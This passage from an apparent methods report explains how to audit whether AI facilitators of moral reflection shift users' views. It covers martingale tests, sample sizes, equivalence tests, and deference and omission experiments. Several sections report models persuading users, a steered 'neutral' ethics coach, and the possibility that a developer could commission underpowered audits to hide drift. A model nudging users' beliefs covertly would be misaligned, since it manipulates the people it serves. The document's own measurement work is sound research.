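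Another possibility is that the model gave users useful evidence. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) notes that a rational person expects their credence to stay the same on average (it is a martingale). But if a claim is true, credence in it tends to rise. A model with better evidence than its users would therefore move them in a direction that anyone who knew the answer could predict.

People also break the rule without AI. Augenblick and Rabin analyzed geopolitical forecasts by more than 3,000 people and found that the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An audit should therefore compare the predictability of users' revisions with that in the control arm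 rather than with zero.

#### Uses on language models

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the property to models' own beliefs by regressing the change in a model's stated belief during its reasoning on the belief it started with. A positive score means that the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. Scores were positive in 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning. They averaged 0.103 on contested questions from a forum where people invite others to change their view, and 0.037 on forecasting questions. Measurement noise is an unlikely cause, because independent noise pushes the score below zero.

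Akke and colleagues found the opposite pattern when models planned laboratory experiments, with all five models overreacting to new results. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the same property to judge whether a model's belief stays stable across its successive answers. These studies do not measure influence on users, but an auditor can apply their methods to users' credences instead of the model's beliefs.

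#### Why ratings are a poor fit

The rule fits credences much better than attitude ratings. A 5 on an agreement scale may express how strongly someone feels, and people can reasonably expect their feelings to soften after a conversation. Ratings also lack a natural scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that some rational process could produce any sequence of changes in a number if that number can represent the expected value of anything. A credence avoids this problem because it must lie between 0 and 1, and this range also determines how much uncertainty each credence implies.

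An auditor who wants to use this test should therefore add a question that users answer with a percentage. Some users will not think that a moral claim can be true or false, so the auditor could ask how likely they are to accept the statement after considering every argument they find relevant. The alignment slope does not need this question because it works with ordinary ratings.

### Users and items as samples

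The slope calculated from five pairs of averages ignores how many users lie behind each average. A mixed model uses every individual change at once. In its basic form:

change = slope × position + arm + item + user + noise

For model C's users, "position" is half the default gap on that item, and for model D's users it is minus half that gap. The predicted changes in the two arms then differ by the slope times the whole gap, as before. The arm term accounts for any constant difference in style between the arms, and the item term accounts for any shift common to all users on that item.

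The user and item terms are random effects, meaning the model treats these users and items as samples from larger populations. Without them, 1,000 users who each rate five items would count as 5,000 independent observations, and the standard error would be too small. The slope should also be allowed to vary between items, because a facilitator may influence people more on promises than on meat, and five items provide little evidence about its influence on moral questions in general.

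Published studies differ in what they treat as random effects. Rahman and colleagues used a random effect for each participant but treated their three dilemmas as fixed, so their result generalizes more safely to other people than to other dilemmas. In the study of edited social media posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model rewrite the same post many times, and used random effects for the post and for the wording of the instruction.

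The choice of outcome variable matters as much as the random effects. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) fits mixed models to the absolute size of users' opinion changes and to the gap between the user's opinion and the model's. The absolute size cannot reveal drift because it counts moves toward the model and moves away from it equally. The gap is ambiguous because the study measured the model's stance again after the conversation, so a sycophantic model could close the gap even if the user never moved. An audit for drift avoids both problems by keeping the direction of each change and using default positions recorded before the study.

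### Testing the spread separately

None of these tests measures homogenisation. The simplest way to measure it is to compare the standard deviation of users' answers before and after revision. Regression to the mean should not change the standard deviation if both rounds are equally noisy, because the new noise spreads answers out as much as the old noise did.

Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between each participant's answers and the average answers of everyone else in the same arm. If three users answer 2, 4 and 6, their distances are 3, 0 and 3, with a mean of 2. If they later answer 3, 4 and 5, the mean distance is 1. Leaving each person out of the average matters in small groups, where their own answer would pull the average toward it. The distances are not independent, because each person's answers affect everyone else's distance in the arm. The researchers therefore also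 shuffled people between arms and recalculated the averages each time to see how large a difference chance could produce.

A control arm is also essential for testing changes in the spread of opinions. Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of opinions rose after the conversations (p < .01), but the difference from the control group was not significant (p = .07). Tests of spread are also less sensitive than tests of averages, so a study large enough to find drift may miss homogenisation. For this reason, Rahman and colleagues report the minimum detectable effect alongside their null results.

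Drift can reduce the spread of answers near the end of a scale because users can't move past the limit. On a 7-point scale, if users who answered 5, 6 and 7 all wanted to move up one point, their new answers could only be 6, 7 and 7. An auditor who finds both drift and a smaller spread on an item should check whether the spread also fell on items where users had room to move.

### Many items and repeated looks

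An auditor who tests each of 20 items at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and no model has any influence. The alignment slope avoids most of this problem by combining all the items in one test, so the auditor should name it in advance as the main test. Tests of individual items still help locate the drift, but they need a correction for multiple testing.

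Suppose that five items have p-values of .001, .012, .014, .03 and .20. Three common corrections give different answers:

- Bonferroni's method compares every p-value with .05/5, or .01, and accepts only the first item.
- Holm's method compares the smallest with .05/5, the next with .05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. It accepts three items and gives the same protection against even one false alarm.
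- The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted items. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its rank times .05/5 and accepts everything up to it, which here means four items.

Holm's method is better suited to publicly accusing a particular model, and the Benjamini-Hochberg method to finding items that deserve a follow-up study. Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues compared the six models' effects on each of 12 topics and found a significant difference on one, emissions targets (p = .01), but it was no longer significant after correction.

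Checking the same test repeatedly also produces more false positives. An auditor monitoring a service might check the p-value every week and raise the alarm when it first falls below .05. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated survey experiments with no real effect and checked an ordinary p-value after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. It fell below .05 at some point in about 35% of the simulations.

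*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes the traditional solution as fixing the times of the checks in advance, as clinical trials do. This is difficult for a monitor with no planned end. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) proposed p-values for online experiments that remain valid no matter how often someone checks the results or when they stop.

Such a method can work like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis of no drift as each user's answers arrive, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. An auditor who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. In simulations by Molitor and colleagues, a test built this way kept false alarms below 5%. The test also accounts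 for several answers coming from the same respondent, which an audit of moral items requires.

This protection requires stronger evidence. By their formula, a test tuned to the planned sample size needs an estimate about 3.0 standard errors from zero at that size, compared with 1.96 for a single planned test. The split of 85 to 55 (z = 2.54) would be significant under the single test but would not raise the alarm under monitoring. However, monitoring can end a study early when the effect is strong. For moderate effects, at least half of the simulated studies often stopped before the planned sample size, and the average saving frequently exceeded 25%. The auditor has to choose the tuning before monitoring begins.

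### Reading the results together

The table assumes random assignment, little dropout and a control arm that spent as much time reflecting as the chat arms.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Most revisions go toward the default, but equally often in the control arm | No evidence of drift; the scale, noise or reflection itself can explain the pattern |
| The slope is positive, and each arm moves toward its own default relative to the control arm | Directional drift in both arms, though the cause may be good arguments |
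| The slope is positive, but only one arm differs from the control arm | Evidence of drift with that model; the other may have little influence or an effect too small to detect |
| The slope is near zero, and both arms move the same way relative to the control arm | A leaning the models share, or an effect of talking with any chatbot |
| The slope is near zero, but the arms differ by a similar amount on every item | A difference in style, or in some other feature unrelated to the measured defaults |
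| The slope is negative | Users react against the models, or the stated defaults are a poor guide to what the models emphasize |
| The slope is near zero with a wide confidence interval | No conclusion; the study was too small |
| The slope is near zero with a narrow interval, and neither arm differs appreciably from the control arm | Any drift on these items is probably small |
| The spread falls relative to the control arm, while the average stays the same | Homogenisation without directional drift |
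| Users on both sides become more extreme relative to the control arm | Reinforcement of existing views, as sycophancy would produce |
| The facilitator's identity predicts changes in credence across many items | Users allow too little for the model's selection of considerations, or one model is more informative |

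## How many users, revisions and models an audit needs

A study with 50 users per facilitator would usually miss a small drift, so an auditor who runs one and finds no drift has learned very little. The number of users needed depends on the smallest drift worth finding, how stable people's answers are, and whether the verdict concerns one model or models in general. The auditor can settle all of this before recruiting anyone.

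### Comparing two arms

When the analysis adjusts for each user's first answer, the number of users in each arm is:

n per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the smallest difference between the arms' averages that the auditor wants to find, in standard deviations of users' answers. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, d = 0.1 means 0.15 points. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of finding a true difference of size d, at 80%. At that power, d is the study's minimum detectable effect. The test-retest correlation is r, and 1 − r² is the share of the variation in final answers that first answers cannot predict.

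The table uses the dilemma retest's correlation of .66. It also gives the cost of two less efficient analyses.

| Difference (d) | Adjusting for the first answer | Subtracting the first answer | Ignoring the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 per arm | 43 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 222 | 267 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 886 | 1,068 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 3,544 | 4,270 | 6,280 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many users. Analyzing raw change scores requires about 20% more users than adjusting for the first answer, because subtracting the whole first answer adds its noise to the score. If r is the correlation between the first and revised answers, the variance of the change scores is 2(1 − r) times that of the answers, compared with 1 − r² after adjustment. When r is .5, subtracting the first answer is no better than ignoring it.

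The two analyses can also give somewhat different estimates. When Rahman and colleagues ran both on their value questionnaire, adjustment raised the estimated effect of Gemini from 0.31 to 0.39 points but barely changed the estimates for the other two models. An auditor should therefore choose one analysis in advance.

A pilot study to measure r is worth the money, because at d = 0.1 the audit needs 566 users per arm if r is .8 and 1,178 if it is .5. The audit also has to allow for dropout. The first experiment by Lyu and colleagues lost 21% of its recruits over three waves, and at that rate the audit would have to recruit about 1,126 people per arm to finish with 886.

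The choice of models affects the number of users needed even more. Suppose the true alignment slope is 0.0535, as in the earlier example, and answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Models A and B, whose defaults on the promise item are 2.5 points apart, would move their users 0.13 points apart, or 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting this difference takes about 1,100 users per arm. With two steered versions whose defaults are 5 points apart, it takes about 280 per arm.

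Asking each user about several items helps, but less than adding users. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 130 people each responded to two moral dilemmas, and the intraclass correlation was .227, meaning that 22.7% of the variation in answers came from differences between people. The 260 answers therefore gave about as much information as 212 independent ones (260 / 1.227). If users' changes were correlated to the same degree, discussing five items with each user would reduce the 886 users needed per arm to about 340, and twenty items would reduce it to about 240. Each arm would still need about 200 users however many items each one discussed. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a methods paper on whether psychologists should add trials or participants, favors adding participants. Even five items would demand a lot of each user, because each item needs its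 own conversation.

### Counting revisions

An auditor who only counts directions needs enough revisions, and most users don't revise. If revisions would split evenly without a lean, the number required to find a share p going toward the default is:

revisions = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Detecting a share of 55% takes about 783 revisions. At a revision rate of 14%, this requires about 5,600 user-item pairs, where a pair is one user's answers about one item. Detecting a share of 60% takes about 194 revisions, or 1,400 pairs. The earlier example of 1,000 users, with 85 revisions toward the default and 55 away, was slightly too small by this standard, because a lean of that size would produce a significant result in about 72% of such studies.

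These figures apply when the expected share is known to be 50%. If the auditor has to estimate it from a control arm, distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 1,565 revisions in each arm. The control arm may also produce fewer revisions per user. In the study by Li and colleagues, only 6.4% of the people who watched an unrelated video changed position, and at that rate 1,565 revisions would require about 24,500 users.

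These numbers are large partly because a 55% share reflects a very small drift. If changes in ratings follow a normal distribution and only the largest 14% count as revisions, a drift of 0.1 standard deviations sends about 61% of revisions toward the default. A 55% share corresponds to a drift of about 0.04 standard deviations. Counting revisions also ignores how far people moved, so under the same assumptions it takes about twice as many users as averaging the ratings. It makes sense to plan the audit around ratings and also report the counts, because readers find them easier to picture.

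### Which effect to plan for

Conventional effect-size labels, such as "medium", are a poor guide to how many users an audit needs. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* had an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.45, which it calls roughly a medium effect. If half of people would otherwise give a certain answer, an odds ratio of 3.45 raises that to 78%. By contrast, the lean in the example of 1,000 users shifted the balance of opinion by only 3 percentage points.

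Earlier results can mislead too, because when the true drift is small, a small study reaches significance only if it overestimates that drift. With 50 users per arm and r = .66, an estimate must be at least 0.29 standard deviations to be significant. If the true drift were 0.1, every study of this size that reported a significant drift in the right direction would have overstated it by a factor of about three or more.

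A better starting point is the effect of models instructed to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each person either discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position, or was in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. They moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.9 points under the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points (an assumption), these are effects of about 0.38 and 0.64. An audit could detect the first with 63 users per arm.

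Unintended drift is probably smaller than the effects of deliberate persuasion in these experiments, where supplying information worked best. An instruction to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. Deep canvassing, in which the model draws out and listens to the user's views before it argues, is the strategy closest to what a facilitator does, and it did worse than the plain instruction. A facilitator also has no target position, so its emphasis may favor different sides in different conversations.

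The effects also fade with time, and a month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42% of the immediate effect. Similar fading would reduce the average effect to about 0.15 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 394 users per arm instead of 63. An auditor whose main comparison comes weeks after the conversation should base the sample size on the effect expected at that point.

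A small drift can matter because it goes in the same direction for everyone, so it doesn't average out. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* cites an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Suppose 1% of them think through a moral question on which opinion is evenly divided, and the model shifts their views by 0.05 standard deviations. A net 2% of them, or about 180,000 people, would cross the midpoint. No single user would notice the shift, and a study with 50 people per arm would almost certainly miss it.

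So the auditor has to decide how much drift would be worth acting on, and statistics can't settle that. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes a study planned to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, a quarter of the persuasive effect in its pilot. The researchers wrote that they had "no scientific justification for this number". They wanted 90% power and assumed that what they knew about participants beforehand would explain half of the variation in the outcome. Their simulations called for 500 people per arm. The formula above, with 1.28 in place of 0.84, gives 467.

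An effect of 0.1 is a reasonable target for an audit of moral reflection to detect. An effect that size would move about 4% of users across the midpoint on an evenly divided question, and the 886 users per arm needed to detect it are within the budget of a serious study. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, there is a case for 0.05. Much smaller targets soon become impractical. Detecting an effect as small as the 0.034 that Velez and colleagues estimated for eight weeks of covert persuasion would take about 7,700 users per arm.

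### Showing that drift is small

Missing a real effect is a type II error. *How big a sample do I need?*, a textbook chapter on evaluating treatments, explains that small samples can lead researchers to wrongly conclude that a treatment does nothing. With 50 users per arm and a true drift of 0.1, an audit has only about a 10% chance of a significant result. A developer who wanted a clean record could therefore commission audits of this size and expect most of them to miss the drift.

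To support a claim that drift is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since the starting assumption is that the drift is at least as large as some margin, and the data have to rule that out. The procedure has three steps:

1. Before the study, choose the largest drift that would be acceptable, such as 0.1 standard deviations in either direction.
2. Test whether the drift is significantly below +0.1, and separately whether it is significantly above −0.1, each at the 5% level.
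3. Conclude that the drift is within the margin only if both tests succeed. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and +0.1.

If the true drift is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires:

n per arm = 2 × (1.64 + 1.28)² × (1 − r²) / 0.1² ≈ 967

The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because either test could fail, so each needs a 90% chance of passing. With 50 users per arm, the 90% interval is about 0.49 standard deviations wide, which is too wide to fit into a range of 0.2 whatever the estimate. The interval can fit only with about 306 or more users per arm. Clearing a model with a real but harmless drift of 0.05 takes about 2,800 users per arm, more than clearing one with no drift.

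An equivalence test can only rule out differences larger than its margin. Before their main experiment, Rahman and colleagues used equivalence tests to compare their three parallel questionnaire forms with one another and with the full questionnaire. All 24 comparisons passed with a margin of 0.5 points. But the effects they later found were all smaller than that, so forms could have passed while differing by more than the effect under study. Varying the order of the forms, which they also did, protects better against such differences.

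A study can find a statistically significant drift and also pass an equivalence test. With 5,000 users per arm, an estimate of 0.05 would be clearly above zero and below 0.1. The auditor should then report that drift exists but is smaller than the threshold chosen beforehand.

### When the models are the sample

All of these calculations apply to audits of specific, named models. An audit of whether one version of Claude moves its users toward its defaults needs many users and items but only that one model, because the model is not a sample from a larger group. The result may not apply to the next version.

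The claim that AI facilitators cause directional drift is different, because it covers models that nobody tested. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in a review of experiments with more than one random factor, describe a psychologist who compares a new therapy with a standard one. The result should hold for other therapists as well as other patients. With only three therapists in each group, one gifted therapist could make a therapy look effective, and adding patients would only give a more precise measure of that therapist's talent. In an audit, the models correspond to the therapists and the users to the patients.

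Suppose that an audit tests six models with 600 users each, and that which model a user had explains 1% of the variation in users' changes (an intraclass correlation of .01). For the overall average, this clustering gives:

design effect = 1 + (600 − 1) × 0.01 = 6.99

The 3,600 users are then worth 3,600 / 6.99, or about 515 independent ones. Spreading the same users over more models recovers much of the loss:

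| Models | Users per model | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600 | 6.99 | 515 |
| 12 | 300 | 3.99 | 902 |
| 60 | 60 | 1.59 | 2,264 |

Adding users per model hardly helps, because each model can contribute at most 1/0.01, or 100, to the effective sample. Six models could therefore contribute at most 600, even with a million users each. When a study samples both people and stimuli, adding people raises its power only up to a ceiling below 100%, which depends on the stimuli. The moral items in an audit limit its power in the same way.

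Even a correlation of .01 means that models' effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the drift the audit is looking for. Six models also leave only five degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to 2.57. Even with a control arm large enough to make its own error negligible, the six-model audit could reliably detect an average drift only if it were at least about 0.15 standard deviations of users' changes. An analysis that ignored the clustering would put this minimum at 0.05.

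Nobody has measured this correlation for moral facilitators. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, four commercial models had effects of 8.6, 9.1, 10.5 and 11.8 points. If opinions again have a standard deviation of 25 points, that spread implies a correlation of roughly .003 to .006, depending on whether the analysis adjusts for first answers. However, all four models were instructed to push in an assigned direction. Facilitators without such instructions could differ in direction as well as strength, which could make the correlation higher.

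The same experiments illustrate how little one can learn about models in general from having many users. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points in persuasion, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.1. Among models that commercial developers had trained further using their own methods, the estimated gain was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Thousands of people had talked with these models, but there were only a few models, and they differed in many ways besides size.

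Researchers often treat the topics in a study as a sample from a larger set, but not the models. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) let the average outcome vary at random between political issues, and included the AI model as a fixed effect in a robustness check. This approach is adequate for conclusions about the models in the study. It assumes that persuasion works equally well on every issue, so the researchers also repeated the analysis with each issue left out in turn.

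Six models from three companies may provide less evidence than six independent models, since they can share training data and methods. So for most purposes, separate verdicts on the few models that most people use are more valuable than a general claim about AI models, and they cost much less to produce.

When users, items and models all vary, a formula gives only a first estimate, so the auditor should simulate the study. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) did this to plan an experiment on when people switch to an AI's suggested answer. The researchers fitted a model to a pilot with 57 people, replaced the pilot's effects with the ones they wanted to detect, and simulated studies with 100 to 500 participants. With 300 participants, more than 80% of the simulated studies detected the effects.

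### What the published studies could have missed

The table applies the same standard to published experiments. Its last column gives the difference each comparison had an 80% chance of finding, assuming r = .66 where the analysis can use a first answer. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, compared a neutral chatbot with two that framed American defense spending in terms of different values. The study is included because its chatbots gave the same facts but differed in their values.

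| Study | Comparison | Users compared | Minimum detectable effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One model with another | 50 and 50 | 0.44 |
| Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | Rule-based with utilitarian chatbot | 60 and 64 | 0.50, or 0.38 with adjustment |
| Lyu and colleagues, second experiment | Rule-based chatbot with control | 92 and 97 | 0.41 |
| Wise and colleagues | Value-framed with neutral chatbot | About 112 and 112 | 0.28 |
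| Hewitt and colleagues | Two models on one topic | About 43 and 43 | 0.45 |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Two models across all topics | About 511 and 511 | 0.13 |

None of these comparisons could reliably detect a drift of 0.1, so their null results can't rule out a drift that small. This doesn't cast doubt on the large effects that some of the studies found.

Rahman and colleagues planned for a medium effect across their four arms, equivalent to a gap of about 0.58 standard deviations between one arm and the other three. All the effects they found were smaller than that, and repeated measurements helped to detect them. The figure of 0.44 comes from the smallest detectable gap between models that they report, 0.37 points, and the formula gives almost the same result (0.42). Their study was even less sensitive to homogenisation. It could reliably detect a change in the spread of people's value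 profiles only if the change was about a quarter of the original spread. They say that they do not treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

Lyu and colleagues report that their first experiment could detect a difference of 0.45 between the chatbots, which matches a one-sided test. The two-sided equivalent is 0.50. The observed differences were all larger than that, so the main result is unaffected. The null result in the second experiment is less secure. Users of the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.10 lower than the control group on deontological inclination, which the researchers treat as no difference. The 95% interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.19, so the experiment can't rule out that the chatbot weakened people's attachment to moral rules by a third of a standard deviation.

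The sample in Wise and colleagues' study was large enough to detect moderate effects, but 178 of the 514 recruits dropped out or failed to complete the required six exchanges. If people who disliked a chatbot's framing left early, the results from the remaining 336 could be biased, and no power calculation would reveal it. The study also used only one model and one policy question.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports a study designed to detect large effects, which by its own calculation needed 35 people for its simplest comparison. It recruited enough people for that, but the sample gives weaker support to its claim that the control conversations produced no changes. At the two-week follow-up, control ratings had changed by an average of 3% from their initial values, with a standard deviation of 30%. With 45 people, the study could reliably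 detect an average change only if it was at least about 13%, or 0.7 points at the control group's average rating. The fall in ratings that the researchers attribute to the chatbot's arguments for leniency was also about 0.7 points in the full follow-up sample. The study could therefore have had a one-in-five chance of missing a control change as large as its main effect.

The study by Hewitt and colleagues is the largest, but dividing its participants among six models, twelve topics and a control group left only about 43 people for each model on each topic. The researchers describe the models' effects as strikingly similar and suggest that this may allay some fears about the influence of particular models. But a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two models on a single opinion would have had only about a 10% chance of being statistically significant. Combining the several proposals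 within each topic would raise that chance somewhat. Pooling the topics would raise it far more, but only if the auditor first scores each item in the direction of the models' default positions. Otherwise, a model that raises users' ratings on one topic and lowers them on another would appear to have no effect.

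## Separating bias from good reasons

Suppose a large enough audit finds that model A lowered users' agreement with the promise item by 0.3 points, compared with people who reflected alone. Because the auditor assigned users at random, model A must have caused the difference. But good teachers also change minds in a predictable direction, so the finding doesn't establish that model A did anything wrong.

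In one experiment, conversations with several models made people more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The models had instructions to include their own thoughts but not to persuade. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that this shift alone is not evidence of bias, because it could have come from better arguments or from the omission of key information. Stray also rejects zero influence as a standard. A developer could train a model until it never changed anyone's vote, but that training would reward the model for withholding good arguments from the people they would convince.

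### Four explanations and their tests

An auditor who finds drift can add arms or tasks to the study to learn why it happened. Several explanations can be true at once.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments for the model's position are better | Other users read the best case for each side, at equal length, without a model | Readers move as far as the model's users |
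| Users learned facts | Users state the reason for their new view and defend it | Users who moved cite true, relevant facts they did not know before |
| Users deferred to the model | Other users see the model's verdict without its reasons | The bare verdict moves them as far as the conversation |
| The model left out one side's considerations | Users then talk with a second facilitator that argues the other way | The shift shrinks or disappears |

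For the reading test, people who hold each view should write the case for it. The auditor should match the two cases in length and number of arguments but not in persuasiveness, since that would remove the difference the test is meant to detect. If readers of both cases also lower their agreement by 0.3 points, model A shifted its users' views no further than a fair presentation of both sides would have. If the readers' agreement doesn't change, the result is less clear, because readers can't get answers to their own objections from a written case, as users can from a model.

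Facts matter most when a belief depends on them. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied how a model talked with people about conspiracy theories they believed. The drop in belief was much smaller only when the model had to persuade without evidence or counterarguments. A version that supplied facts without trying to persuade lowered belief by 0.57 standard deviations, not detectably less than the standard version. In the promise case, the man might learn how often people with his mother's condition are injured at home. The auditor can check for this by asking what he knew before and after, or give everyone the main facts before the first measurement so that learning them cannot cause a later shift.

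To test whether users can defend a revision, the auditor asks them to write their reason for it and answer the strongest objection to that reason. Raters then score the answers without knowing which model each user had. The auditor needs to compare these scores with those of another group, such as users who revised their view after reflecting alone. A good score is only modest evidence that the reason caused the revision, because people can find reasons for a view after adopting it.

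Omission is hard to spot because each question can be fair on its own. The "neutral" ethics coach in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* was instructed to emphasize factors such as irreversible harm and neglected alternatives when the goal was a harsher rating. When the goal was a milder one, it emphasized motives, pressure and the chance to put things right. In both cases it used questions and comparisons.

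A second facilitator can present arguments the first left out. The auditor sends half of model A's users to a facilitator that presents the case for keeping promises, and the other half to a second conversation with model A, so that both groups spend the same time reflecting. If the 0.3-point shift disappears only in the first group, those users' revisions depended on hearing only one side. A forceful second facilitator could also overturn a well-founded view, so it should have the same instructions about tone and length as model A. Another group should talk to the two facilitators in the opposite order, in case people follow whichever they heard last.

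### Deference or reasons

The test for deference has the most evidence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument, from ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice. The table gives the share who judged it right to push.

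| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, verdict only | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Advice without an argument influenced people at least as much as advice with one. *Justification optional*, the published version of the study, suggests that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. People who followed the advice also rated the same words as more plausible when they came from ChatGPT than from the moral advisor, even though they rated ChatGPT lower as a moral authority. People may therefore judge advice plausible partly to justify a choice they have already made, which is a reason for caution about users' own explanations.

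Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied the same question with everyday dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would fetch $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. The researchers distinguish deferring to an advisor, which means treating the recommendation itself as a reason to believe it, from weighing the advisor's reasons for oneself. People who weigh the reasons can learn even from an advisor they distrust, while those who defer may reach the right answer without understanding it and so develop less moral judgment of their own.

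The three studies tested different signs of deference:

- In the first, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o and attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human philosopher. Selfish advice made answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than altruistic advice did, and the label made no significant difference, although people rated the human as more trustworthy.
- In the second, 490 people first asked a model called AdviceAI for help with other problems. Half got useful answers and half got absurd ones, such as a suggestion to deal with lazy colleagues through interpretive dance. AdviceAI then gave sensible advice on the dilemma. Selfish and altruistic advice pushed answers about 24 points apart after a good record and 29 points apart after a bad one, which is not a significant difference.
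- In the third, 663 people received advice to take the selfish option, with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price.

The first two studies are good evidence that the advisor's reputation mattered little. In the second, the 95% interval suggests that a bad record could have weakened the advice by at most about 5 points. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a similar result for factual beliefs. Debunking by a model worked even on people who thought they were talking to a human.

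The third study directly tested the effect of giving reasons. Advice without reasons made answers 6.9 points more selfish, while absurd reasons made them 6.9 points more altruistic. Advice with good reasons did not differ significantly in its effect from advice with none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation if it "seems good enough", and reject it if they notice something obviously wrong.

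The conclusion that good reasons add nothing is less certain. The published averages imply that advice with good reasons shifted answers by about 9.9 points, 3 more than advice without them. The 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −1 to 7, so good reasons might have had no effect or doubled the effect of the recommendation. The advice without reasons also restated the dilemma, including the higher price online. Readers could therefore see the selfish reason, and the recommendation may have drawn their attention to it. The same is true of the trolley problem, where the question itself mentions the five lives.

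Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did matter. Participants in a laboratory heard recorded verdicts on 18 dilemmas, presented as coming from an AI. On 12 dilemmas, the supposed AI chose the option that most people reject. The 42 people who also heard a sentence or two of justification agreed with it more than the 41 who heard only verdicts, by 0.80 standard deviations. Several people in the verdict-only group told interviewers that the AI was soulless or poorly trained. Without reasons, a long run of strange verdicts may look like a malfunction, which would fit the Kent finding that people check advice for obvious faults. But the groups were small, and the study used scripted recordings instead of a real model.

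All these advisors stated a verdict, which a good facilitator does not do. An auditor should therefore also ask users which answer they think the model favors. If they guess no better than chance, deference probably doesn't explain the drift, and omission or better arguments become more likely explanations.

### Human deliberation as a yardstick

None of these tests measures how far a fair process would have moved people. To estimate this, Hewitt and colleagues propose using deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. Their DeliberationBench experiment compared such polls with conversations between 4,088 Americans and six models. It used 65 proposals from four American polls, which were held between 2019 and 2023 and had 2,460 participants in all. The proposals covered 12 topics, including taxes, benefits, voting,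 energy and the design of chatbots.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), GPT-5 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google), Llama 4 Scout (Meta), Grok 4 (xAI) and V3.1 (DeepSeek). In the policy conversations, the only system instruction was not to reveal the model's name or maker. The suggested opening message asked the model to be a discussion partner and help the user explore their own views, so the task resembled ordinary reflection more than persuasion. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

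Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in these conversations (p = .02 for American politics and .01 for chatbots). There was no significant association in the control arm, which discussed travel. The association also held within political parties and among people who started with similar attitudes. The six models did not differ significantly overall in influence, though the study could have missed small differences and a leaning shared by all six. Users rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and compelling than most of the others, so a model's appeal seems to be a poor guide to its influence.

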